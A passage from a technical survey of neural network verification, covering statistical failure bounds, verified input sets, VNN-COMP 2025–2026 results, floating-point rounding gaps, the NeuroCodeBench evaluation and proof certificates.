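Wang and colleagues search for an unfavourable noise distribution instead of choosing one in advance. They train a small neural network to place several clusters of noise around each image so that the classifier fails as often as possible, while every change stays within the limit. This reduced the score from 97.21% under uniform noise to 76.29%. They prove that the minimum score over a set of distributions lies between the score under attack and the score under any one distribution in the set. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same change, the minimum equals the score under attack, because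 such a distribution can repeat the attacker's choice.

The search may not find the minimum, though. Noise that can depend on the image can do at least as much damage as noise that can't, yet the search lowered the score only to 84.17% with image-dependent noise, compared with 73.25% with image-independent noise. The learned score is a tougher test than uniform noise, but it isn't a guaranteed lower bound on robustness.

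### Accumulation over repeated use

A failure probability per run can sound small and still make failure likely over a system's lifetime. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run fails independently with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. That chance first exceeds 50% at 693 runs.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the general form, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), in which each query to a language model has its own probability of a bad answer. They point out that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

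To keep the risk of any failure over n runs below q, the failure probability per run, p, must be at most about q/n. For a 1% risk over a million runs, p can be at most about one in 100 million, and supporting that at 95% confidence takes about 300 million test runs without a failure.

Real runs are often not independent. Suppose a thousand cars use the same network, and a rare kind of fog makes all of them fail on one day in a thousand. Each car has a failure probability of p = 0.001 per day. If failures were independent, the chance that at least one car fails on a given day would be about 63%. Here it is only 0.1%, but when one car fails, they all do. The average is one failure per day in both cases, so p alone is not enough to tell whether failures will be spread over many days or happen all at once.

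A bounded proof, by contrast, holds however many runs there are. If it shows that no run from the starting set fails within k steps, then a million runs of that length will produce no failures, provided that every run actually begins in that set.

### Inputs outside the verified set

That proviso is the bounded method's counterpart to the choice of D. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) notes that a verifier would ideally cover all "reasonable" inputs, but that a reasonable picture of a handwritten digit is hard to define. The paper instead uses small balls around test images, which limit how much each pixel can change, as in the digit-classifier example.

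Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, checked how much such balls cover. They measured the distance between every two images of the same digit in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Even the closest two images of each digit were well over 0.05 apart on the scale from 0 to 1, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. They report that balls around the training images cover 0% of the test images, so a verifier could prove all of those balls safe without covering any test image.

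These distances also make probabilistic robustness, as Mangal and colleagues define it, hard to estimate by sampling. Two real digits are almost never that close together, so a sampler that draws pairs from D would reject nearly all of them.

Geng and colleagues propose defining the input set by the network's behaviour. They record which ReLUs are on, and which are off, in at least 99% of the training images of one digit. The input set is every possible image that produces this pattern. For the digit 1, a verifier proved that the network never gives such an image another label. The set included 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%).

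The larger set introduces the risk that images of the wrong digit also match a pattern. The pattern for the digit 2 matched 792 of the 1,032 test images of 2s and four images with other labels. Proving that the network classifies every match as a 2 would also prove that it misclassifies those four, unless their labels are wrong, as a few in MNIST are.

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) builds the set of inputs with a second neural network that learns from data how images change in practice. The verifier checks the classifier on every image this generator can produce within a certain range. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included a test of this kind with slanted digits. The proof covers only those real slanted digits that the generator can reproduce.

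If a deployed network receives inputs outside the verified set with probability u, its failure probability is at most u, because every failure must come from such an input. For the digit 1, the pattern leaves out 16% of the test images, so on its own the proof guarantees only that about 84% of such images are safe. If the verified set consists of balls that cover no new images, u is close to 1 and the proof puts no useful limit on the failure rate. A change in how often the inputs *inside* the set occur cannot cause a failure, but it can invalidate a purely statistical guarantee.

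### The robustness margin

Some proposals combine a worst-case check for each image with a probability across images. *Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, 2025) starts from an image's critical radius, the largest radius within which no change alters the network's answer. A verifier finds it by trying different radii. For all but a fraction σ of the images, the critical radius is at least as large as the robustness margin. If the margin is 0.02 for σ = 0.05, then 95% of correctly classified images withstand every change of up to 0.02 per pixel, including changes chosen by an attacker.

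The user no longer has to choose a radius in advance, only the fraction σ of images whose critical radius may fall below the margin. To estimate the margin, the user computes the critical radii of a random sample of images and sorts them. With 200 images and σ = 0.05, the 5th and 17th smallest values give an interval for the margin with about 95% confidence, because the number of sampled images below the true margin follows a binomial distribution with a 5% chance for each image.

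Kielhöfer and colleagues also tried a shortcut that assumes the logarithms of the critical radii follow a bell curve. On three digit classifiers, it needed about 100 images to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, while the method using sorted values needed at least 200. The shortcut would be riskier for a σ of one in a thousand, because the estimate would then depend on the far end of the curve, where 100 images provide almost no data.

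The margin deals with an attacker who can alter an image but cannot choose which one. An attacker who can choose will look among the remaining 5% of images, which have no guarantee at that radius.

### What would settle it for a given system

Whether a small failure probability is enough depends mostly on who supplies the inputs. If an attacker can choose them, a measured failure rate is weak evidence, because neither r nor τ has a useful limit. The engineer then needs a proof that covers every input the attacker could send. A long record of failed attacks is the next best evidence, although a better attack may still succeed.

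If nobody is attacking the system, the earlier limits combine into a target for testing. Let n be the number of runs in the system's lifetime, q the acceptable lifetime risk and r the largest shift the engineer expects. The failure rate in use is at most rε, so the lifetime risk is at most nrε, and testing has to establish

ε ≤ q / (n·r)

For a drone that will fly 10,000 times, with a lifetime risk of 1% and r = 5, the target is one failure in 5 million runs. Showing that the drone meets this target takes about 15 million simulated flights without a failure. If the engineer can run that many and can defend the value of r, a small failure probability is enough for this drone.

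The value of r is the hardest part to defend. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) notes that statisticians commonly assume a limit on this ratio, and *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) needs a known upper limit on the shift to guarantee anything about a controller's runs. Test data alone cannot establish such a limit, because conditions that never occurred in testing may occur in use.

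Monitoring can show that a limit on the failure probability no longer holds. *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* (2023) compares the values that neurons take in operation with those they took in testing. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) gives a test for harmful shifts that needs no labels for the new data and has a bounded false alarm rate. Both methods need data from the changed conditions, so the system may already have failed by the time they give a warning.

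A bounded proof doesn't show how often real inputs fall inside the verified set, but an engineer can estimate this from operating records. If 2,995 independently drawn inputs all fall inside, then by the clean-record rule, u, the probability that an input falls outside, is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. The system can also check each input as it arrives and hand control to a simpler backup if the input falls outside the set.

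## Which method copes with larger networks and longer runs?

Fifteen million simulated flights, the figure for the drone in the previous section, would take a lot of computing, but an engineer can work out the cost in advance:

time = number of runs × steps per run × time per step

If each flight lasts 1,000 steps and each step takes a millisecond to compute, 15 million flights take about 174 days on one processor. The runs are independent, so 1,000 processors could finish in a little over four hours. A larger network makes each step slower, and doubling the number of steps doubles the time.

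The running time of a logical search is much harder to predict. It depends mainly on the number of undecided ReLUs, those that could be either on or off given the constraints on the inputs. If there are u of them, the solver may have to search up to 2ᵘ combinations. Each further step of a loop adds another copy of the network, with its own undecided ReLUs. In the running example, only three of the nine ReLUs at horizon 3 are undecided. A loop with 20 undecided ReLUs at every step would have 60 after three steps, and up to about 10¹⁸ combinations.

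### Size is a poor guide to difficulty

*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) includes a small network with three inputs and four ReLUs, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations of ReLUs being on or off. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 3 and that x₃ is 0. The fourth ReLU receives 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 5, which is at most −2, so it is always off. The other three each switch on or off along a straight line, and these lines divide the square of possible inputs into six regions. The network is linear in each region, so a solver has six cases to check instead of 16.

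The same effect appears in much larger networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting the problem into cases. According to Ladner and colleagues, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that the winning tool proved on a set of malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have only about 13,000 parameters each, it proved 54 of 139. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of flight conditions, which probably leaves many more ReLUs undecided.

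Another entry in the competition, Li and Nguyen's Relusplitter, is designed to make problems harder. It rewrites a network to compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs.

How a network is trained also affects how often verification times out. Kaulen trained image classifiers to be easy to verify and gave the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. For networks trained to withstand changes of 2/255 per colour value, widening the layers raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%. For networks trained to withstand 8/255, the share was about 1.3% at either width. Training for the larger changes seems to have left fewer ReLUs undecided, but it also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from about 84% to 57%.

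### Why no known verifier is fast on every network

In the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, once someone proposes which ReLUs are on, linear programming can quickly determine whether a counterexample with that pattern exists. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

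A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit

ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 when that clause is false and 0 when it is true. Let the network's first output be 1 minus the sum of these units, so that it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output adds up

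ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

over all the variables x. This expression is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. A verifier that can decide whether the first output can reach 1 while the second is at most 0 has therefore solved the formula. A formula with v variables and m clauses needs m + 2v ReLUs.

The competition includes 100 problems of this kind by Manino, with up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. Four of the 13 tools solved all of them, given about 100 seconds for each, although 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ assignments. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and these formulas were easier than that. Two other tools found all 50 counterexamples, for which one good guess is enough, but none of the 50 proofs, which have to exclude every assignment.

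The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026, held that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, v, even when the number of clauses is only a fixed multiple of v. The encoding above then has a number of ReLUs proportional to v, so the hypothesis implied a stronger result than NP-completeness, that the worst-case time for verification grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Lower bounds that rested on the hypothesis, including this one, have lost their support, but the proof of NP-completeness never used it and still stands.

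A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not necessarily make a faster network verifier. 2^o(n) describes growth for very large n and gives no running time for a formula of practical size. Translating a network into 3-SAT also enlarges the problem, because the formula must represent the arithmetic. If n ReLUs became n² variables, for instance, an algorithm could be faster than exponential in the number of variables and still take longer than trying all 2ⁿ patterns. The 2026 competition took place in July, before the refutation, so its results cannot reflect any practical effect.

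### What exact verifiers solved in 2025 and 2026

In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Both combine fast bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth, each solving just under 80%.

α,β-CROWN also won the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%. The small drop in 2026 doesn't mean that the tool got worse, because the main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24 and took in several hard ones. The totals are also flattering in both years. More than 1,000 of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN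 solved every one.

Results for individual sets are more informative. These are the shares that α,β-CROWN solved:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Time limit per problem (2026) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 87.5% | 88.5% |
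| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 30 seconds | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Challenging Certified Training | Not listed | 6 minutes on average | Not included | 63.3% |

The largest network has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the tool solved all 18 of its problems. Some of those problems change only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs fixed as on or off. The transformers use operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Several problem sets, including CIFAR-100 and ViT, also exclude problems that a simple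 method could prove, so the percentages of problems solved understate how many ordinary images a verifier can handle.

Verification of ACAS Xu has become much faster. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of about two minutes per problem, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

Two results that look better than the winner's may be unreliable. In 2025, a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so the two tools must disagree on at least 19. Under one of the competition's two scoring rules, the organisers marked 19 of NNV's answers as incorrect. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all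 200 ViT problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. The designers of that set had removed every image on which a standard attack succeeded, so a false proof there would be hard to detect. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

### Loops of many steps

Nearly all of these problems involve a single pass through a network. The competition's controller problems mostly avoid unrolling the control loop. One set, cersyve, covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. In each problem, a tool checks whether a learned certificate satisfies the conditions for an invariant, which involve only one step of the loop. Three tools solved all 12 problems, but the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and someone had to train the certificates first.

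Without an invariant, the verifier has to follow the loop step by step. Sotoudeh and Thakur did this for three controllers, one of which keeps a pendulum upright. Their method divides the set of possible states into regions where the network is linear, as in the example with six regions, and computes exactly which outputs each region can produce. It also reuses work from earlier steps, whereas a solver such as Reluplex has to handle many separate cases. In the same amount of time, the method verified significantly more steps than Reluplex and found a counterexample for one controller. But it works on two-dimensional sets of inputs, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and Aurora's network has 30 inputs.

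For systems with more variables, tools usually replace the exact set of reachable states with a simpler shape that contains it, such as a box. Each step then starts from a box that is already too large, so the error grows. If each step makes the box 10% wider than it should be, it is about 117 times too wide after 50 steps, and will probably overlap an unsafe region that the system never enters. Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes helps, but every split adds computation.

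Rather than improve the verifier, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, trained controllers that are easier to verify. The procedure extends the horizon one step at a time:

1. Split the starting states into a grid of small boxes, and compute bounds on where each box can lead after k steps.
2. If any of these bounds overlap an unsafe region, train the controller further on the boxes responsible.
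3. Store the boxes that come close to an unsafe region, and keep training on them so that later changes do not undo the earlier steps.
4. Increase k by one and repeat.

If one controller cannot be made safe for every starting state, the method trains additional controllers for the rest. Wu and colleagues tested it on lane following, steering a car around obstacles, and three drone tasks, including one with moving obstacles. The verified horizons were up to ten times as long as those of earlier methods. They motivate the method with the example of a drone that needs 50 steps to get past a series of obstacles.

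These long horizons were verified for controllers designed with verification in mind, and a verifier may not be able to handle an existing controller over the same horizon. The method also assumes that another ReLU network describes the environment, so the proof applies to the real drone only as far as that network is accurate.

### Racetrack with 150 million states

Sampling avoids the growing boxes because each run follows a single state. A follow-up to the Racetrack crash maps, by the same researchers, tested how well this works on larger problems. They redrew the large track on finer and finer grids, increasing the number of states from millions to almost 150 million. At each scale they trained five networks, then estimated the probability of reaching the goal from every square, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence.

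The number of runs per square barely changed as the map grew, but the runs became longer because a car has to cross more squares to reach the goal. The time per square therefore grew in proportion to the size of the map, as the formula at the start of this section predicts.

The number of runs varied much more with how well the network was trained. Barely trained networks nearly always crashed and well-trained ones nearly always reached the goal, so both were quick to analyse. Half-trained networks took the most runs, because the simulator kept sampling until its estimate was precise enough, and an estimate is least certain when about half of the runs fail.

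The same pattern appeared within a single track. Near the starting line, a poor network almost never reached the goal and was easier to analyse than a good one. In the first bend, the poor network sometimes succeeded and sometimes crashed, and analysing it took far longer than analysing the good network. A simple hand-written driver also needed more runs than the trained networks because its results varied more.

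The experiments in the scaling study took 158,377 processing hours in total, or about 18 years on one processor. Checking a single property from a single starting square takes far less time. The total is so high because the researchers made a separate estimate for every square, and a finer grid has more squares. Checking every starting state individually therefore takes a lot of computing time even with sampling, although the work is easy to divide among machines.

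The study enlarged the environment but did not test larger or more complex networks. Each call to the small Racetrack network took 1 to 4 milliseconds. A network that processes camera images would take longer.

### When a proof costs less than sampling

A proof can be faster than sampling when the network is small and runs only once. α,β-CROWN needs two seconds for many ACAS Xu problems. In that time, a simulator that takes one millisecond per call could test 2,000 inputs. If none failed, the test would show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 0.15%, while the proof covers every input in the set. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would take about 3 billion calls, or 35 days on one processor.

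For long loops the advantage is usually reversed. In the VerticalCAS check described earlier, proof time grew roughly fourfold with each step. At that rate, a proof for all 25 steps before the aircraft meet would take more than ten million years. Today's verifiers are faster than the one in that 2020 experiment, but even a tool 1,000 times as fast could cover only about five more steps in the same time.

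By contrast, supporting a limit of 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 clean runs. At 25 steps per run, the networks give advice 7,475 times, which takes seconds at a millisecond each time. But the engineer would first have to decide how likely each of the pilot's responses is, whereas the proof covers all of them.

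## Does the guarantee hold for the software that is deployed?

The VerticalCAS proofs, like most of those described so far, apply to a network that calculates with exact real numbers. An aircraft's computer rounds the result of nearly every addition and multiplication, so a property proved for the network may not hold for the deployed software.

### What rounding changes

Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers widens as the numbers get larger. It is about 0.00000095 between 8 and 16, and twice that between 16 and 32.

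Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate the consequences with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. At x = 15 it equals 15/16, or 0.9375, and a program using 32-bit arithmetic gets this right. At the slightly larger input 15.00000286, the program returns a smaller value, 0.93749994. The exact denominator, 1 + x, is 16.00000286, which lies halfway between two 32-bit numbers. The processor rounds it up to 16.00000381, so the result of the division is too small.

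An error in the eighth digit rarely matters by itself, but a network can magnify it. In the running example, the three units should cancel exactly for every state above 0.2202. In 32-bit arithmetic they can miss by about 0.00000006, and the output weight of 20,000 turns this into 0.0012, six times the width of the spike. A run from 0.8828 then goes wrong:

| Arithmetic | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
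| Exact | 0.8828 | 0.4414 | 0.2207 | 0.11 |
| 32-bit | 0.8828 | 0.4402 | 0.2201 | 2.03 |

A solver that works with real numbers could correctly prove that every starting point between 0.8825 and 0.8831 is safe, but the 32-bit program would still exceed the limit when started at 0.8828.

These figures assume that the program performs the operations in the order written in the formula for N. A different order would generally produce different errors, because in floating-point arithmetic (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging trained networks, does not specify the order, so the same file can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

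Engineers often shorten the numbers further to save energy on small devices, which they call quantisation. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give an example with two ReLUs:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

The property requires an output of at least 2.7. It holds for the input (0.749, 0.498), which gives 2.745. If numbers are stored with only six binary digits after the point, each one is a multiple of 1/64. The inputs are then rounded down to 47/64 and 31/64, the output falls to about 2.69, and the property fails.

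An attacker can exploit such gaps. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard trained image classifiers and constructed images that contradict a verifier's claims of robustness. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic in use, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. The paper also proves that a verifier can account correctly for its own rounding errors and still be wrong about the deployed network, because the deployed network makes its own rounding errors.

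The evidence is less worrying for networks that nobody has tampered with. Manino and colleagues translated networks from two VNN-COMP problem sets into C code and re-ran the counterexamples that verifiers had found. Of 208 violated properties, 206 still had a working counterexample. The test provides little evidence about the competition's proofs, because running a network on a few inputs cannot confirm a claim about all inputs.

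One defence is to prove the property with a margin. If the program's output never differs from the exact output by more than e, a proof that the exact output is at least c + e shows that the program's output is at least c. But the bound e has to hold for every input in the set and for every order of operations that the deployed machine might use. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees of this kind are significantly harder to compute. In a loop, e also has to cover error that grows from step to step. In the run above, the error grows from 0.0012 after one step to 1.9 after three.

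### Checking the program bit by bit

The alternative is to verify the program itself with a bounded model checker for C code, such as CBMC or ESBMC. The engineer writes the network in C, marks its inputs as arbitrary, and adds "assume" statements to restrict the inputs and "assert" statements to specify what must be true of the output. The checker unrolls the program's loops, then represents each 32-bit number as 32 true-or-false unknowns and each arithmetic operation, including rounding, as a logic circuit connecting those unknowns. A solver then searches for values of the unknowns that make an assertion fail.

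The program for SoftSign takes two arbitrary numbers and asserts that the function never returns a smaller result for the larger one. The assertion fails for 15.0 and 15.00000286.

In this form, a ReLU is easy to handle because one bit of the number gives its sign. Multiplication is harder because multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers can take 24 × 24 = 576 single-bit products, which the circuit must then add up. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 multiplications.

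Researchers first applied the approach mainly to quantised networks, which store numbers in fewer bits. According to Sena and colleagues, Giacobbe and colleagues encoded such networks bit by bit and found that the verdict could differ greatly from the one for real or floating-point numbers. Song, Manino and colleagues (2021) then presented *QNNVerifier*, the first open-source tool for the task. It converts a trained network into C, and the user adds the assumptions and assertions. A separate program computes lower and upper limits for every neuron, which QNNVerifier inserts as further assumptions to shrink the search. QNNVerifier also replaces curved functions such as the hyperbolic tangent with lookup tables accurate to within 0.002, and passes the result to ESBMC.

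The limits and tables speed up the search by orders of magnitude. But unless the deployed program uses the same tables, the tool has checked a slightly different function from the one deployed.

Sena and colleagues verified networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour this way. Song and colleagues found that using fewer bits shortened the search only below 16 bits, and only for some properties. In the worst case, verifying a quantised network is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Most researchers think some of these problems are much harder than the NP-complete ones.

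### NeuroCodeBench: 912 tasks with known answers

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test how far these tools can be trusted on neural network code. It contains 912 C programs, each labeled with whether a given property holds. The property holds in 450 programs and fails in 462. For functions with a single input, they determined the label by trying all of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit values. They designed other networks so that the answer was known in advance. The weakest labels are the 125 "safe" ones for networks from VNN-COMP. They took those labels from verifiers that work with real numbers.

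Eight verifiers each had 15 minutes per task. On average, a verifier answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest.

CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 false alarms, in which it reported a violation that does not exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. This table shows where they succeeded, with CBMC's wrong answers in brackets:

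| Type of task | Tasks | Correct, average of eight tools | CBMC | ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 69 (7) | 72 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 23 (33) | 27 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 22 (33) | 25 |
| Networks with a limited slope | 108 | 9.8% | 55 | 16 |
| Networks that encode logic formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 41 (24) | 16 |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 45 | 6 |
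| Networks that repair corrupted inputs | 80 | 5.9% | 36 (24) | 0 |
| Controllers from VNN-COMP | 296 | 3% | 80 | 0 |
| Probability estimators from VNN-COMP | 35 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Most of CBMC's false alarms come from functions such as the exponential. The C99 standard leaves their accuracy to whoever writes the library, and CBMC lets them return almost any number. When Manino and colleagues gave CBMC the source code of one such library, false alarms fell from 121 to 25, while correct answers fell only from 371 to 354.

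A user can also catch false alarms without changing the checker. CBMC prints a full counterexample with each alarm, and running the network on that input shows whether the violation is real. This filter might discard some correct alarms, if a violation exists but CBMC gave the wrong example. A false proof is more dangerous because it comes with no counterexample to test. Of the eight tools, only PeSCo produced false proofs, which made up 10 of its 34 "safe" verdicts.

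The results are much worse on whole networks. On the logic-formula networks, ESBMC solved every task with five variables, four with eight, and none of the larger ones. Four verifiers described in the previous section, which work with real numbers, solved every problem of this kind with up to 100 variables. An engineer can often get either a bit-precise answer for a single layer or an answer for the whole network that ignores rounding, but can rarely get a bit-precise answer for the whole network.

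### A bug that produced hundreds of false proofs

ESBMC's clean record is recent. Manino and colleagues, who all help develop ESBMC, ran its past versions on the same 912 tasks. Only 450 of the tasks are safe, but the 2022 version declared 584 safe, and 234 of those verdicts were false proofs. They traced the surge in false proofs to a faulty implementation of k-induction, the rule that extends a bounded check to runs of any length. Nobody noticed the fault until the first version of NeuroCodeBench appeared.

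The 2023 version still gave 295 wrong verdicts, and the 2024 version gave none. The repair also cut the number of correct proofs from 345 to 76, so many of the earlier ones had probably been right by luck. In 2025, ESBMC gave 231 correct answers but ten false proofs. The 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no false proofs.

### How a competition catches a false proof

Most problems in VNN-COMP have no known answer, so the organisers find mistakes by comparing the tools' results. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second must produce a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter test introduced in 2026. The organisers run the network on the submitted input in a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. The input refutes another tool's proof only if it meets the conditions and its output violates the property, with no tolerance for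 either. If the output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input keeps its points, but the other tool's proof stands. In earlier years, a tolerance applied to the conditions, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could in principle both count as correct.

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being penalised is below 1 in 16. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier problems but scored −3,270 on that set because the organisers penalised 86 other answers.

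The system can miss a false proof if no tool finds a counterexample, and it cannot distinguish a proof from a good guess. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs and reports a property as proved if the range of those outputs contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". In the 2026 results, SobolBox was credited with 204 proofs and received only two penalties.

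Two sets of problems test the verifiers more directly. One consists of networks that encode logic formulas and have known answers. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples planted where the usual attacks are unlikely to find them. On its 60 problems, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found 45 counterexamples and PyRAT found 7.

The published error counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they do not show how common false proofs are. A new tool called Agate has the most errors, 955, at least partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples.

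### Proofs that a second program can check

Users don't have to trust a verifier if it outputs evidence they can check. A counterexample is such evidence, because anyone can run the network on it. When the verifier finds no counterexample, it needs to supply a certificate. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form, a tree that copies the verifier's search. Each branching point splits a ReLU into its two cases, and each end point contains a short proof that the case is impossible.

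That short proof is a list of multipliers. Take the branch of the running example in which the first unit is off at the third step. It contains these conditions:

x₂ ≤ 0.22,  x₃ ≤ 0.5x₂,  1 < x₃

Multiplying the first condition by 0.5 and adding the other two unchanged cancels the unknowns and leaves 1 < 0.11, which is false. So no values satisfy all three conditions, and the certificate for this branch is the list of multipliers (0.5, 1, 1). Finding the multipliers requires a linear-programming solver, but a checker can verify them with only multiplication and addition.

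In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checker does this with exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect it. The time needed to check one list grows in proportion to the size of the conditions and the multipliers. The main difficulty is the number of lists. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the size of a proof from Marabou, a well-known verifier, depends on how many times Marabou split a ReLU, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

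A small checker is much easier to inspect than a full verifier, and some verifiers now contain code that people did not write by hand. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It received no penalties in the main track, but that does not rule out bugs, since nobody found ESBMC's bug until a suitable test existed. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory certificates as a long-term goal for the competition.

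Checking a certificate would have exposed that bug, but it cannot reveal that the formula describes a different system from the one deployed. If the formula uses real numbers, the certificate proves the property only for exact arithmetic, and the deployed program can still violate it because it rounds to 32-bit floating-point numbers.

### Statistical tools make mistakes too

Statistical model checkers need much less code to reach a verdict, but many use unsound statistical methods. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of 11 tools. Five of the eight tools that let the user fix the number of runs use a sound method for that option. When the user instead sets the precision and the tool determines when to stop, only two of ten do. Most of the others stop as soon as an interval looks narrow enough, which is unsound for the reason given in an earlier section.

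How much stopping at a narrow interval reduces accuracy varies from case to case. In the earlier example, a 95% interval was right only about 39% of the time. In tests of 44 other cases based on standard models, with each analysis repeated 5,000 times, stopping this way gave clearly too many wrong answers in 16. In the worst case the interval was right 72% of the time, but the average was close to 94%.

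These errors are easier to repair than a solver's. If the engineer fixed the number of runs in advance, anyone can recompute a Clopper-Pearson interval from just two numbers, the runs and the failures. If the tool chose when to stop, recomputing the interval is not enough, because what those numbers show about the failure rate also depends on the stopping rule.

### What each method still takes on trust

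Unlike the logical checks in this section, sampling can run the deployed program itself. If the test uses the same compiled file on the same kind of processor, the result includes the effect of every rounding error without anyone having to model it. In the running example, the 32-bit program fails from about as many starting points as the exact system, though some of the points differ, so sampling still gives a failure rate of about 0.22%.

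A test on a different machine lacks this advantage, and a network like those of Szász and colleagues could pass it and then misbehave in use. A bit-by-bit proof has a similar weakness, because it applies to the C code as the checker interprets it, and some compiler settings let the compiler reorder the arithmetic.

Running the real program does not make the surroundings real. A simulator still supplies the traffic, the wind or the other aircraft. Suppose that from any state, the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most τ, the total variation distance introduced earlier. Over a run of k steps, these differences add up to at most kτ, so

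true failure probability ≤ ε + kτ

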